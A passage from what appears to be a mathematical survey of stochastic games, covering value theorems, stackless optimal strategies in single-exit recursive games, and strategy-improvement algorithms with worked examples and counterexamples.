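Once a game has a value, both players have ε-optimal strategies for every $\varepsilon>0$. In a turn-based game these can be pure, because each matrix $h$ or $u$ has a single row or column. The theorem does not bound the memory these strategies need, because the promises and the responses to them may depend on the entire history, and the 1975 theorem only establishes that a winning strategy exists. Martin's theorem applies equally to the original snowball game and the repeated one, although only the repeated one requires infinite memory.

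For turn-based games with finitely many states, a later theorem by Gimbert and Florian Horn (2010) recovers some of this information. If the objective does not depend on any finite beginning of the play, both players have exactly optimal strategies, and playing optimally takes no more memory than winning with probability 1.

### When one player can randomise blindly

Both value theorems allow both players to randomise. For some objectives only one of them has to. Le Roux (2018), in *Concurrent games and semi-random determinacy*, considers finite concurrent games without chance, in which each move produces a colour and player 1 wants the sequence of colours to satisfy some condition. He assumes three things about the condition:

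- Any shuffle of two winning sequences wins.
- A winning sequence still wins after losing a finite beginning.
- A sequence also wins if each of its finite beginnings appears, arbitrarily late, somewhere inside a winning sequence.

Then either player 1 has a pure winning strategy from some state, or player 2 wins with probability 1 from every state by choosing among all actions at random, with the same positive probabilities at every stage and in every state.

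For example, suppose the colours are numbers and player 1 wants their running total to stay bounded. Each player picks one of two sides, and the total goes up by 1 if they match and down by 1 if they do not. If player 2 tosses a coin every time, then with probability 1 there are runs of increases of every length, so the total is unbounded whatever player 1 does, even if player 1 uses the past. If instead player 1 chooses whether the total goes up or down, and player 2 chooses only whether it moves by 1 or 2, then player 1 can win without randomising by always moving back towards 0.

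Le Roux's proof generalises the argument from runs of luck. If player 1 has no winning strategy, player 2 could defeat player 1 by seeing each move in advance and choosing the right answer. A player 2 who plays at random gives those answers by chance for any number of rounds in a row, again and again. By the third assumption, player 1 loses any sequence that contains such stretches of every length. Parity and mean payoff do not satisfy this assumption, since long bad stretches do not lower an average if they are rare enough, so the theorem does not apply to the Big Match.

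### What each proof delivers

| | Algebraic proof (Mertens and Neyman) | Topological proof (Martin, Maitra and Sudderth) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Mean payoff and whatever reduces to it | Every bounded Borel payoff |
| States | Finitely many | Countably many |
| Strategy | Explicit, built from discounted games | Exists, without a usable description |
| Memory | The current state and one number | Possibly the whole history |
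| Reach of one strategy | All long games, and all discount factors close to 1 | The payoff it was made for |

Martin's theorem covers payoffs that Mertens and Neyman's theorem about averages does not, such as whether the runner in the repeated snowball game gets home infinitely often. The runner can do this with probability close to 1, but against a thrower who keeps waiting, the trips become so rare that the average number per round is 0.

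For the mean payoff, the algebraic theorem is stronger than Martin's. Martin's theorem gives a value to the lower limit of the averages and a value to the upper limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the two values are equal, although Gimbert lists their equality as a corollary. With countably many states they can differ even when neither player has a choice. For example, suppose play runs through an endless line of states whose rewards are the doubling blocks of 1s and 0s from the example about Gillette's proof. The running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so there is no uniform value. With finitely many states, the two values are equal because of Mertens and Neyman's strategies.

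When there are infinitely many states, the topological theorem is often the only general one available. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (2023) extends its technique to several players and shows that each has a single strategy whose guarantee is nearly the best possible after every history. A finite game with a call stack is a game with countably many states, one for each pair of a vertex and a stack. With finitely many actions and a bounded Borel payoff, it has a value, even if playing well requires strategies that depend on the stack.

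## Least fixed points with a call stack: single-exit recursive games

Etessami and Yannakakis proved that in one large class of games with a call stack, the minimiser has an optimal strategy that uses neither the history nor the stack. Their proof adds a case for calls to the least-fixed-point argument for concurrent reachability games.

### Components, boxes and the stack

A recursive stochastic game has finitely many components, which can call one another like procedures in a program. Each component is a finite graph with an entry, where play comes in, and one or more exits, where play leaves. At some of the other vertices, the next vertex is random. At the rest, the two players choose actions simultaneously, and the pair of actions determines the next vertex.

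A component can also contain boxes, each of which calls some component, possibly the one that contains it. A box has one call port, and one return port for each exit of the component it calls. When play reaches the call port, the box goes on top of the stack and play jumps to the entry of the called component. When play reaches an exit of that component, the box comes off the stack and play continues from the matching return port.

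A state of the whole game is a pair $\langle\beta,u\rangle$, where $u$ is the current vertex and $\beta$ is the stack, the list of boxes whose calls have not returned. If box $b$ calls a component with entry $en$ and exit $ex$, then calling and returning are the moves

$$\langle\beta,(b,en)\rangle\to\langle\beta b,en\rangle,\qquad\langle\beta b,ex\rangle\to\langle\beta,(b,ex)\rangle,$$

where $(b,en)$ is the call port and $(b,ex)$ the return port. All other moves leave $\beta$ alone. Since $\beta$ can grow without limit, a finite description produces infinitely many states.

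In a termination game, play starts at a vertex with an empty stack, and the maximiser tries to reach an exit of the same component with the stack empty again. The payoff is the probability that this happens. The minimiser wins if play gets stuck in a loop or the call stack grows forever.

The number of exits limits how much information a call can return. With a single exit, the call returns only the fact that it has ended. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) compares single-exit components to functions without a return value. In its example, a scheduler can run a computing task in one piece or split it into three subtasks, and can send each subtask either to a fast server that crashes with probability 0.4 or to a reliable one that a more urgent job may interrupt. The components for the task and the subtask have one exit each, while the one that handles interrupts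 needs two because it can return 0 or 1. Entries act as parameters and matter much less, because any game can be rewritten so that every component has a single entry.

Single-exit games are related to two much older models. In a branching process, each individual has a random number of children of various types, and the question is whether the population dies out. In a stochastic context-free grammar, randomly chosen rules replace symbols by strings of letters and further symbols, and the question is whether the process ever leaves only letters. In *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations*, Etessami and Yannakakis translate both models into single-exit components with chance alone, and back, without changing the probabilities.

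| Recursive game | Program | Branching process | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Procedure | Type of individual | Symbol to be replaced |
| Box | Call | Child | Symbol on the right side of a rule |
| Exit with an empty stack | The program halts | The population dies out | Only letters remain |

A population reproduces all at once, while a program runs its calls one after another, but the order does not affect whether the process ends. In the game version, players choose how some types reproduce, with one trying to cause extinction and the other trying to prevent it.

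### Strategies that ignore the stack

The state of a recursive game includes the call stack, so a memoryless strategy may choose a different action for every stack, and describing it may require an infinite list. A stackless and memoryless strategy depends only on the current vertex $u$. A player who uses one plays a procedure the same way whatever called it, and treats all individuals of a given type alike, however many others are alive. There are only finitely many pure strategies of this kind.

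In turn-based games, it is fairly easy to show that players can ignore the history if they can still see the call stack. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this in the journal version of *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* for every turn-based termination game, with any number of exits. The minimiser has an optimal pure memoryless strategy, and from any given starting state the maximiser has an ε-optimal one. The maximiser picks a $k$ for which the game limited to $k$ moves has nearly the full value. Only finitely many states can be reached in $k$ moves, so the maximiser can play an optimal memoryless strategy of the finite game on those states, in which leaving them counts as a loss. Showing that players can also ignore the stack is much harder and relies on the single-exit restriction.

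### A procedure that calls itself twice

Suppose first that chance makes all the decisions. A procedure exits at once with probability $p$ and otherwise calls itself twice in a row. Let $x$ be the probability that it ever returns. After the first call returns, the second has the same chance of returning as the first had, so

$$x=p+(1-p)\,x^2.$$

The solutions are $1$ and $p/(1-p)$. For $p=1/3$ they are 1 and 1/2, and the right answer is 1/2.

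To see why, count the runs of the procedure that have yet to take place. The count starts at 1. Each run lowers it by one if the procedure exits at once, and otherwise raises it by one, because two new runs replace the old one. So at each step the count goes down with probability 1/3 and up with probability 2/3. It drifts upwards, and with positive probability it never reaches 0. By the gambler's ruin formula, a random walk of this kind gets from 1 to 0 with probability $p/(1-p)$.

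The number 1 also solves the equation, because a procedure always returns if its calls always return. That reasoning is circular, but iterating from 0 avoids the circularity because each iterate is the probability that the procedure returns without its calls nesting beyond a certain depth.

| Levels allowed | Probability of returning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| 2 | 11/27 ≈ 0.407 |
| 3 | 0.444 |
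| 4 | 0.465 |
| No limit | 0.5 |

At $p=1/2$ the two solutions merge and the procedure returns with probability 1, although the expected number of runs is infinite. The iterates converge slowly in this case, and the error is still about 0.002 after 1,000 iterations. At $p=0.49$ the probability of returning is 0.961. Whether the procedure returns with probability exactly 1 therefore depends on the value of $p$, whereas in a finite Markov chain, whether play reaches a target with probability exactly 1 depends only on which transitions are possible.

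Etessami and Yannakakis describe a procedure that exits with probability 1/2, gets stuck with probability 1/3 and calls itself five times in a row with probability 1/6. It returns with probability about 0.5055, the least nonnegative solution of $x=\tfrac16x^5+\tfrac12$. By Galois theory, this number cannot be written exactly using only rational numbers, arithmetic and roots.

### Equations with products

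For a single-exit termination game, take one unknown $x_u$ for each vertex $u$. There are four kinds of equation.

| Vertex $u$ | Equation |
|---|---|
| Exit | $x_u=1$ |
| Chance vertex | $x_u=\sum_v p_{uv}\,x_v$, where $p_{uv}$ is the probability of moving to $v$ |
| Call port $(b,en)$ | $x_{(b,en)}=x_{en}\cdot x_{(b,ex)}$ |
| Vertex where the players choose | $x_u=\operatorname{val}A_u(x)$ |

The entry of the matrix $A_u(x)$ for a pair of actions is $x_v$, where $v$ is the vertex that pair leads to. Without calls, these are the equations of a finite concurrent reachability game.

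The product is correct for two reasons, both of which depend on the single exit. First, to finish from a call port, play must return from the call and then finish from the return port. With one exit, play always returns to the same port with the same stack, so the chance of finishing from there doesn't depend on what happened during the call. Second, the players' aims during the call are fixed. The maximiser wants the call to return and the minimiser wants it not to, whatever comes afterwards.

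With two exits, the maximiser may prefer one of them in one calling context and the other in another. If chance makes all the decisions, a sum over the exits $ex'$ of the called component repairs the equation:

$$x_{((b,en),ex)}=\sum_{ex'}x_{(en,ex')}\cdot x_{((b,ex'),ex)},$$

where each unknown now names the exit that play should reach. Players, however, cannot in general make every term of such a sum as large or as small as possible at the same time.

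The products also suggest why the stack should not matter. Suppose play is at $u$ with boxes $b_1,\dots,b_m$ on the stack. To finish, it has to get out of the current component and then through the rest of each pending call. If $q$ is the vector of values, the chance of finishing is therefore worth

$$q_u\cdot q_{(b_m,ex_m)}\cdots q_{(b_1,ex_1)}.$$

The stack multiplies every entry of the matrix game at $u$ by the same constant. If the constant is positive, the optimal mixed actions stay the same. If it is 0, the maximiser's payoff is 0 whatever the players do.

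The chance equation is really a special case of the last one. Suppose two players at a vertex go to $v$ if their actions match and to $w$ if they differ. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_v&x_w\\x_w&x_v\end{pmatrix}$$

has value $\tfrac12(x_v+x_w)$, because either player can force even odds by tossing a fair coin. Etessami and Yannakakis use this to remove chance from any single-exit concurrent game without changing its value. Other fractions take several tosses. For odds of 1 to 2, for example, two tosses give four equally likely results, of which one leads to $v$, two lead to $w$ and the last starts the tossing again.

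### The house with extra rounds

The house game becomes harder for the searcher if, after a near miss in the cellar, the searcher has to win two more games in a row, each under these same rules. The house is then a component that calls itself twice. It has only one exit, which is reached by a find, and an escape leads to a trap that play never leaves.

If $x$ is the value, the matrix game has 1 for a meeting in the attic, $\tfrac12+\tfrac12x^2$ for a meeting in the cellar and 0 otherwise. The formula $ad/(a+d)$ gives

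$$x=\frac{1+x^2}{3+x^2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x^3-x^2+3x-1=0.$$

The only real solution is about 0.361, compared with 0.414 in the original game. Both players should pick the attic with probability $d/(1+d)$, which again equals the value.

They should do so in every game, however many are still outstanding. With two more games to win after the present one, the searcher's overall chance is $0.361^3$, about 0.047. That is much worse than at the start, but the best way to play the current round is the same.

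### What the maximiser can secure

Let $x^0$ be the zero vector, and let $x^{k+1}=P(x^k)$, where $P$ is the right-hand side of the equations. Sums, products and values of matrix games never decrease when their non-negative inputs increase, so $P$ is monotone. As in the finite case, the vectors $x^k$ increase to a limit $q$, which is the least non-negative solution.

For each $k$, the maximiser can finish from $u$ with probability at least $x^k_u$. This is trivial for $k=0$. If it holds for $k$, the maximiser handles $k+1$ as follows:

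- **Where the players choose:** play an optimal mixed action of $A_u(x^k)$, and then use the strategy for $k$ from the next vertex.
- **At a chance vertex:** wait for the move, and then use the strategy for $k$.
- **At a call port:** use the strategy for $k$ from the entry, as though the call were a new game, and after the return use the strategy for $k$ from the return port.

In the last case the call returns with probability at least $x^k_{en}$. After any such return, play finishes with probability at least $x^k_{(b,ex)}$, so the probability that the call returns and play then finishes is at least $x^k_{en}\,x^k_{(b,ex)}$.

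The maximiser can thus get as close to $q$ as desired. But this strategy must store a number for each pending call to determine which strategy to resume after the return, so it is neither memoryless nor stackless. Unlike in the finite case, the number does not count moves. By Etessami and Yannakakis's bounds, in a turn-based game $x^{k+1}$ lies between the value with $k$ moves allowed and the value with $2^k$ moves allowed, since each call can double the length of play.

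### The minimiser's induction

Now let $x$ be any non-negative solution of the equations. At each vertex $u$ where the players choose, the minimiser plays an optimal mixed action of $A_u(x)$, whatever the stack. This is a stackless and memoryless strategy. Whatever the maximiser does,

$$\Pr\nolimits_u(\text{termination within }k\text{ moves})\;\le\;x_u\qquad\text{for every }k.$$

The proof is by induction on $k$. Exits, chance vertices and the players' vertices work as they do in a finite game, so only call ports need a new argument.

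To finish from $(b,en)$ within $k+1$ moves, play must get from the entry to the exit of the called component in at most $k$ moves, and then from the return port to the end in at most $k$ moves. Since the minimiser ignores the stack, it plays inside the call exactly as in a new game starting at $en$ with an empty stack. By the induction hypothesis, the call returns within $k$ moves with probability at most $x_{en}$.

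After the return, the maximiser may use anything learned during the call. But any way of doing so is just another strategy for a game that starts at the return port, and the hypothesis covers all strategies of the maximiser. So after every possible course of the call, play finishes in time with probability at most $x_{(b,ex)}$. The probability of both is at most

$$x_{en}\cdot x_{(b,ex)}=x_{(b,en)}.$$

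If the minimiser's actions depended on the stack, the first step would fail, because the call would no longer be a copy of a game to which the hypothesis applies.

Letting $k\to\infty$ and taking $x=q$ shows that the minimiser holds the maximiser to at most $q$. So the value is $q$, and the minimiser has an optimal stackless and memoryless strategy. As in finite games, this argument does not need Martin's theorem.

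### A worked example with two players

Etessami and Yannakakis illustrate the theorem with a game that has a single component $f$. From its entry, play goes

- with probability 1/2 to a pair of calls to $f$, one after the other, and then to the exit;
- with probability 1/4 straight to the exit;
- with probability 1/4 to a vertex $u_1$, where each player chooses left or right.

The choices at $u_1$ lead to the following.

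| | Minimiser: left | Minimiser: right |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: left | One call to $f$, then the exit | A fair coin decides between the exit and one call to $f$ followed by the exit |
| Maximiser: right | The minimiser decides between the exit and one call to $f$ followed by the exit | A loop that never ends |

Let $x$ be the value at the entry. One call followed by the exit is worth $x$, the coin toss is worth $\tfrac12(1+x)$, the minimiser's decision is worth the smaller of $x$ and 1, and the loop is worth 0 in the least solution. For $x$ between 0 and 1 the matrix game at $u_1$ is therefore

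$$\begin{pmatrix}x&\tfrac{1+x}{2}\\[2pt]x&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry is the smallest in its row and a largest one in its column, so the matrix game has value $x$. The equation for the entry becomes

$$x=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14+\tfrac14x,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad2x^2-3x+1=0,$$

with solutions 1/2 and 1. The value is the smaller one, 0.5. The first of the two calls in a row starts from a call port worth $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, because both calls have to return, and the coin toss is worth 0.75.

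Neither player needs to randomise in this game. The maximiser goes left at $u_1$. The minimiser also goes left, and would choose the call over the exit. In general, the minimiser may need to randomise, even with irrational probabilities, as in the house.

The minimiser must again use the least solution. If every unknown is set to 1, all the equations hold and every entry of the matrix at $u_1$ is 1, so every action looks optimal. But if the minimiser then always goes right, the maximiser can go left, and play reaches the exit with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5.

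### Turn-based games: both players can ignore the stack

In single-exit termination games where only one player chooses at each vertex, both players have optimal strategies that are pure, stackless and memoryless. Etessami and Yannakakis (2005) stated this theorem with a proof sketch in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*, and the journal version gives the full proof.

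The minimiser's half follows from the induction above, because every matrix game now has a single row or column, so a pure action is optimal in it.

As in finite games, a maximiser who moves to an arbitrary best successor at each vertex may never reach the target. In a recursive game, this can happen because the maximiser makes one call after another and never terminates.

Etessami and Yannakakis instead start from any pure stackless and memoryless strategy $\sigma$ of the maximiser and improve it. Let $q^\sigma$ be the vector of probabilities that $\sigma$ guarantees from each vertex. If $q^\sigma$ satisfies all the equations, then $\sigma$ is optimal, because $q^\sigma$ is at least the least solution $q$, which is the value, and no strategy guarantees more. The equations at exits, chance vertices, call ports and the minimiser's vertices always hold, so an equation can fail only at a vertex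 $u$ of the maximiser where $\sigma$ moves to $v$ although another successor $w$ has a higher guarantee. The natural fix is to switch from $v$ to $w$ at $u$.

Showing that the switch helps takes some work, because the guarantee at $w$ was computed for the old strategy, and play from $w$ may come back to $u$ any number of times, under many different stacks. The proof therefore cuts the game at $u$, so that play reaching $u$ goes to the exit of the component with probability $t$ and into a trap otherwise. One number $t$ is enough for all stacks, since the minimiser's aim at $u$ is always to keep the current call from returning. Let $f_z(t)$ be the probability of finishing from vertex $z$ in the cut game when the maximiser uses $\sigma$ elsewhere and the minimiser plays optimally.

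The turn-based version of the last example shows how this works. The maximiser alone decides at $u_1$, with the same four options: one call, the coin toss, the vertex where the minimiser decides, and the loop. If $\sigma$ chooses one call, the equation for the entry is the same as before, so the entry and $u_1$ are both worth 0.5. The coin toss is worth 0.75, so the maximiser should switch to it.

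With $u_1$ cut, the entry's equation is $x=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14+\tfrac14t$. Its least solution is $1-\sqrt{(1-t)/2}$, so the coin toss is worth

$$f(t)=1-\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{2}}.$$

After the switch, $u_1$ and the coin toss have the same value, which is the least solution of $f(t)=t$. The solutions are 0.875 and 1, so the value is 0.875. This raises the value of the entry from 0.5 to 0.75. Every other option is now worth at most 0.75, less than the coin toss, so the strategy is optimal.

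In general, the minimiser has finitely many pure stackless and memoryless strategies, and one of them is a best reply in the cut game. For each of them, the probability of finishing from $w$ is a power series in $t$,

$$g(t)=c_0+c_1t+c_2t^2+\cdots,$$

where each $c_n\ge0$ adds up the probabilities of the finishing paths that pass through $u$ exactly $n$ times. Since its coefficients are non-negative, $g$ is increasing and convex, and $g(1)\le1$ because it is a probability.

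Let $t_1$ be the old worth of $u$. By assumption $w$ was worth more, so $g(t_1)>t_1$ for every one of these series. Then $g(t)>t$ for all smaller $t$ as well. Otherwise the graph of $g$ would be on or below the diagonal at some $t<t_1$ and again at $t=1$, and a convex curve cannot rise above the diagonal between two such points. So $f_w(t)=t$ has no solution in $[0,t_1]$, and the new worth of $u$ is larger than $t_1$. Every $f_z$ is non-decreasing, so the switch does not lower the worth of any other vertex.

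Each switch thus gives a strategy that is strictly better at one vertex and no worse at the others. The maximiser has only finitely many pure stackless and memoryless strategies, so the switching eventually stops, and the last strategy is optimal. Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis (2019), in *Recursive stochastic games with positive rewards*, find that both players also have optimal strategies of this kind when the payoff is a total of positive rewards, even though that total may be infinite.

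In a concurrent game the maximiser may have to randomise, so there are infinitely many stackless and memoryless strategies to consider, and a sequence of improvements may never end.

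## Strategy improvement: finite games and single-exit recursive games

Even if a sequence of improvements never ends, the payoffs guaranteed by its strategies may converge to the value of the game. The method is then an algorithm for approximating the value. Convergence also implies that the maximiser has ε-optimal memoryless strategies, since every strategy in the sequence is memoryless.

### Hoffman and Karp's method

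Ronald Howard introduced strategy improvement for Markov decision processes in 1960, under the name policy iteration. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp extended it to two players in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*. For discounted and stopping games, the method works as follows:

1. Choose any memoryless strategy $\sigma$ for the maximiser.
2. Solve the decision process that the minimiser faces against $\sigma$. This gives a vector $q^\sigma$, the expected payoff that $\sigma$ guarantees from each state.
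3. Solve the matrix game $G_s(q^\sigma)$ at every state $s$, and let $\sigma'$ play the maximiser's optimal mixed action in each.
4. Replace $\sigma$ by $\sigma'$ and go back to step 2. Stop if no matrix game had a value above $q^\sigma(s)$.

Vrieze describes the mirror image, which improves the minimiser's strategy instead.

Consider a game with two states, Hall and Vault. In Hall, each player picks 1 or 2. If both pick 1, play moves to Vault. If both pick 2, the minimiser pays 1 and play stays in Hall. If they pick differently, nobody pays and play stays in Hall. In Vault, neither player has a choice, and the minimiser pays 4 before play returns to Hall. After every stage, the game ends with probability 1/2.

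If Hall is worth $x$, then Vault is worth $4+x/2$, and the matrix game in Hall is

$$\frac x2+\begin{pmatrix}2-\frac x4&0\\[2pt]0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

By the formula for such matrices, the maximiser should pick 1 with probability $1/(3-x/4)$. The minimiser has two pure memoryless replies to a maximiser who always picks 1 with probability $p$. If the minimiser always picks 1, the payoff is $8p/(2+p)$, and if the minimiser always picks 2, it is $2(1-p)$. The maximiser guarantees the smaller of these payoffs. The first two improvements, starting from $p=1/2$, are as follows.

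| | Probability of 1 | Minimiser always picks 1 | Minimiser always picks 2 | Guarantee in Hall | Value of the matrix game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.136 |
| First improvement | 4/11 ≈ 0.364 | 1.231 | 1.273 | 1.231 | 1.244 |
| Second improvement | 13/35 ≈ 0.371 | 1.253 | 1.257 | 1.253 | 1.254 |

The value is $7-\sqrt{33}$, about 1.255. Two rounds of value iteration from the same starting guarantee only reach 1.195.

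To see why the guarantee never falls, let $T$ be the Shapley operator and $T_\sigma$ the version of it in which the maximiser has to play $\sigma$. The vector $q^\sigma$ is the only fixed point of $T_\sigma$. Since $T$ allows the maximiser the best mixed action in each state, $Tq^\sigma\ge T_\sigma q^\sigma=q^\sigma$. The new strategy $\sigma'$ plays exactly those best actions, so $T_{\sigma'}q^\sigma=Tq^\sigma\ge q^\sigma$. Applying $T_{\sigma'}$ again and again therefore gives a sequence that never decreases, and it converges to the only fixed point of $T_{\sigma'}$, which is $q^{\sigma'}$. Hence

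$$q^\sigma\;\le\;Tq^\sigma\;\le\;q^{\sigma'}\;\le\;v.$$

Each improvement is at least as good as a round of value iteration, so the guarantees converge to $v$. If $Tq^\sigma=q^\sigma$, then $q^\sigma$ is the value and $\sigma$ is optimal.

Vrieze also describes a family of methods by Johannes van der Wal that solve the one-player problem in step 2 approximately, using a fixed number of rounds of one-player value iteration. One round gives Shapley's value iteration, and infinitely many give Hoffman and Karp's method. All of these methods converge in discounted games.

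Hoffman and Karp's own theorem is about the mean payoff. Step 2 then produces a single number $g$, the average payoff per stage, and a vector $w$ of relative values, with $w=0$ in a chosen reference state:

$$g+w(s)=\min_b\sum_a\sigma(s)(a)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,b)(s')\,w(s')\Big].$$

Step 3 uses $w$ as the continuation values. Hoffman and Karp proved that $g$ and $w$ converge, and that in the limit the local matrix game at each state $s$ has value $g+w(s)$. The limit of $g$ is then the value of the game, and optimal actions in the limiting matrix games form optimal memoryless strategies.

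Their proof assumes that the game is irreducible, meaning that play keeps returning to every state under every pair of pure memoryless strategies. This rules out any game with an absorbing state and at least one other state. Some restriction is necessary because the method produces only memoryless strategies, and no memoryless strategy guarantees more than 0 in the Big Match.

### Reachability games

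Reachability games need a different version of strategy improvement. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that Hoffman and Karp's assumption makes these games trivial, since the maximiser then reaches the target with probability 1 from every state. Without the assumption, the argument above fails because $T_{\sigma'}$ may have several fixed points.

On the icy path, for example, the method could switch from running with probability 1/2 to always hiding, which is also optimal in the matrix game for $x=1/2$. The guarantee would then drop from 1/2 to 0.

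Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by keeping every strategy proper, meaning that play reaches either the target or a state of value 0 with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. They first find the states of value 0 and make them absorbing. The maximiser starts by choosing uniformly among all actions in every state, and changes this choice only in states where the matrix game has a value strictly above the current guarantee.

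The uniform strategy is proper. If the opponent could trap play in some set of states against a maximiser who plays every action with positive probability, no action of the maximiser would lead out of the set. The opponent could then trap play there against every strategy, so these states would have value 0.

The improvements also keep the strategy proper. Suppose the opponent could trap the new strategy in a set $C$ whose states all keep recurring. The old strategy was proper, so the maximiser must have changed the action in some state of $C$. The next step is to consider the states of $C$ with the highest old guarantee.

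- In a state where the action changed, the expected old guarantee of the next state is higher than that of the present one, so play sometimes moves to a higher state. A state with the highest guarantee in $C$ therefore cannot be one of these.
- In a state where the action did not change, the expected old guarantee does not fall. From a highest state, play therefore moves only to other highest states.

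So play never leaves the highest states. Since every state in $C$ recurs, $C$ consists only of highest states and therefore contains no state where the action changed, which is a contradiction.

Under a proper strategy, the game ends with probability 1. The one-player operator then has only one fixed point with the correct payoffs in the absorbing states, so the argument for discounted games still works. Each new guarantee is at least what one round of value iteration produces from the old one. The guarantees therefore lie between the iterates $u_n$ and the value, and they converge to the value because the iterates do.

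On the icy path, this version starts at the value and stops immediately, whereas value iteration from 0 only approaches it. In the snowball game without ice, the runner's probability of running is successively 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the guarantee is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The method never stops because the runner has no optimal strategy. In the house game the searcher has an optimal strategy, but the method still runs forever, because its guarantees (1/3, 2/5, 7/17 and so on) are all rational and the value, $\sqrt2-1$, is irrational.

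In a turn-based reachability game, strategy improvement can start from a pure proper strategy and keep every later strategy pure. It then stops at an optimal strategy, because there are only finitely many to try.

Local improvements do not always lead a safety player to an optimal strategy. Suppose that in some state the player can either stay put or take a gamble that leads to permanent safety with probability 1/2. Gambling guarantees 1/2. Staying put for one step and then gambling also guarantees 1/2, so no local change is an improvement, even though staying put forever is safe with probability 1.

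Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a step that solves a turn-based game built from the whole concurrent game. Their earlier, simpler algorithm for safety games had an error in its convergence proof that they could not repair. The new algorithm gives guarantees for the safety player that approach the value from below. Combined with the reachability player's guarantees, these guarantees bound the value from both sides, so a user can tell when the approximation is good enough.

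### Updating both players at once

Hoffman and Karp's method solves a decision process in every round. In 1969 Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a method for discounted games that needs less computation per round. It takes both players' optimal actions from the local matrix games and computes the payoff of this pair of strategies, which only requires solving a system of linear equations.

When the method works, it is very fast. In the game with Hall and Vault, one round from $x=1$ gives $54/43$, about 1.2558, which is closer to the value (1.2554) than the result of two rounds of Hoffman and Karp's method. But this exceeds the value, so the maximiser cannot guarantee it. In general, the payoff of a pair of strategies is not a guarantee for either player, and it need not move towards the value from round to round.

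A game with one live state shows how the method can fail. Each entry is the stage payoff and the probability that play continues.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, continue with probability 3/4 | 6, continue with probability 1/4 |
| Bottom | 2, continue with probability 3/4 | 1, continue with probability 3/4 |

The value is 8, with the maximiser playing Top and the minimiser playing Right. Starting from $x=0$, the matrix game has the solution Top and Left. If both players do this forever, the payoff is $3/(1-\tfrac34)=12$. For $x=12$ and then for $x=4$, the matrix games are

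$$\begin{pmatrix}12&9\\11&10\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}6&7\\5&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix game for $x=12$ has the solution Bottom and Right, whose payoff is $1/(1-\tfrac34)=4$. The matrix game for $x=4$ has the solution Top and Left, whose payoff is 12, so the method alternates between 12 and 4 forever. Hoffman and Karp's method finds the value after one improvement even if it starts from the worse strategy, Bottom. Bottom guarantees 4, Top is optimal in the matrix game for $x=4$, and Top guarantees the value, 8.

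According to Vrieze, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved that their method converges when the discount factor is below 1/3, and under a condition on the transition probabilities. Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair claimed in 1973 that it always converges, but van der Wal gave a counterexample showing that their proof could not be repaired.

Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators* that updating both players at once can also fail in turn-based reachability games. They also study equations in which each unknown is a minimum, a maximum or a weighted sum of other unknowns, and the weights may be negative. For some of these systems, value iteration converges but even updating one side at a time diverges. This does not happen in games because their weights are probabilities. With negative weights, the operator no longer preserves order,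 which the proof of Hoffman and Karp's method requires.

### A repair that failed

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method is Newton's method for the equation $Tx=x$. Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski (1991) tried to stop the cycling by taking shorter steps, a standard remedy for Newton's method. Their algorithm measures the error by the sum of the squares of $Tx-x$ over all states. It starts with the full step and shortens it by a fixed factor until this sum falls by a required amount.

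This works in the cycling game. At $x=12$ the squared error is 4, and the full step to $x=4$ leaves it at 4. A half step leads to $x=8$, where the error is 0.

The published proof that the algorithm always converges is wrong. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, found a three-state game in which the algorithm never completes its first step. Only the minimiser has a choice, and only in state 1, which leads to state 2 or state 3. Play then stays in that state forever. The payoff at each stage is $-\sqrt2/2$ in state 1, $-1/2$ in state 2 and $1/2$ in state 3, and the discount factor is 0.6.

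The algorithm starts with 0 in every state, so moving to state 2 and moving to state 3 look equally good to the minimiser. Suppose it picks state 3, which is wrong. The Newton step then lowers the number for state 2 and raises the one for state 3. As soon as it has done so, however slightly, the minimiser prefers state 2, and the error in state 1 grows faster than the errors in the other two states shrink. After a step of length $\alpha$, where $\alpha=1$ is the full step, the squared error has gone from 1 to about

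$$1+0.12\,\alpha+1.13\,\alpha^2.$$

This is larger than 1 for every positive $\alpha$, so the algorithm goes on shortening the step forever.

The proof assumed that a short enough step always reduces the squared error. This is true where the squared error is differentiable, but the squared error has kinks where a player's optimal action changes, and the example starts on a kink. The original theorem requires a different starting vector, and Badger and colleagues give a second example in which the algorithm fails from that vector. They also suspect that the algorithm could start away from a kink and approach one in smaller and smaller steps.

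Their own algorithm keeps the fast step but checks its result. It computes the payoff of the pair of strategies and finds the largest error in any state. If this error is at most $\lambda$ times the previous one, possibly after a few rounds of value iteration, the algorithm accepts the result. Otherwise it discards the result and performs one ordinary round of value iteration. The error therefore shrinks by at least a factor of $\lambda$ in every round, as in value iteration.

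In the cycling game, the algorithm without extra rounds rejects the jump from 12 to 4 because the error is 2 at both. It moves to $T(12)=10$ instead and reaches 8 in at most two more rounds. In Badger and colleagues' experiments, this algorithm was about as fast as the unchecked method, which cycled on some inventory problems.

### Improving one vertex of a recursive game

Etessami and Yannakakis extend the one-sided method to concurrent termination games with single-exit components. Let $\sigma$ be a stackless and memoryless strategy of the maximiser, and $q^\sigma$ the vector of probabilities that it guarantees. At every vertex $u$ where the players choose,

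$$q^\sigma_u\;\le\;\operatorname{val}A_u(q^\sigma),$$

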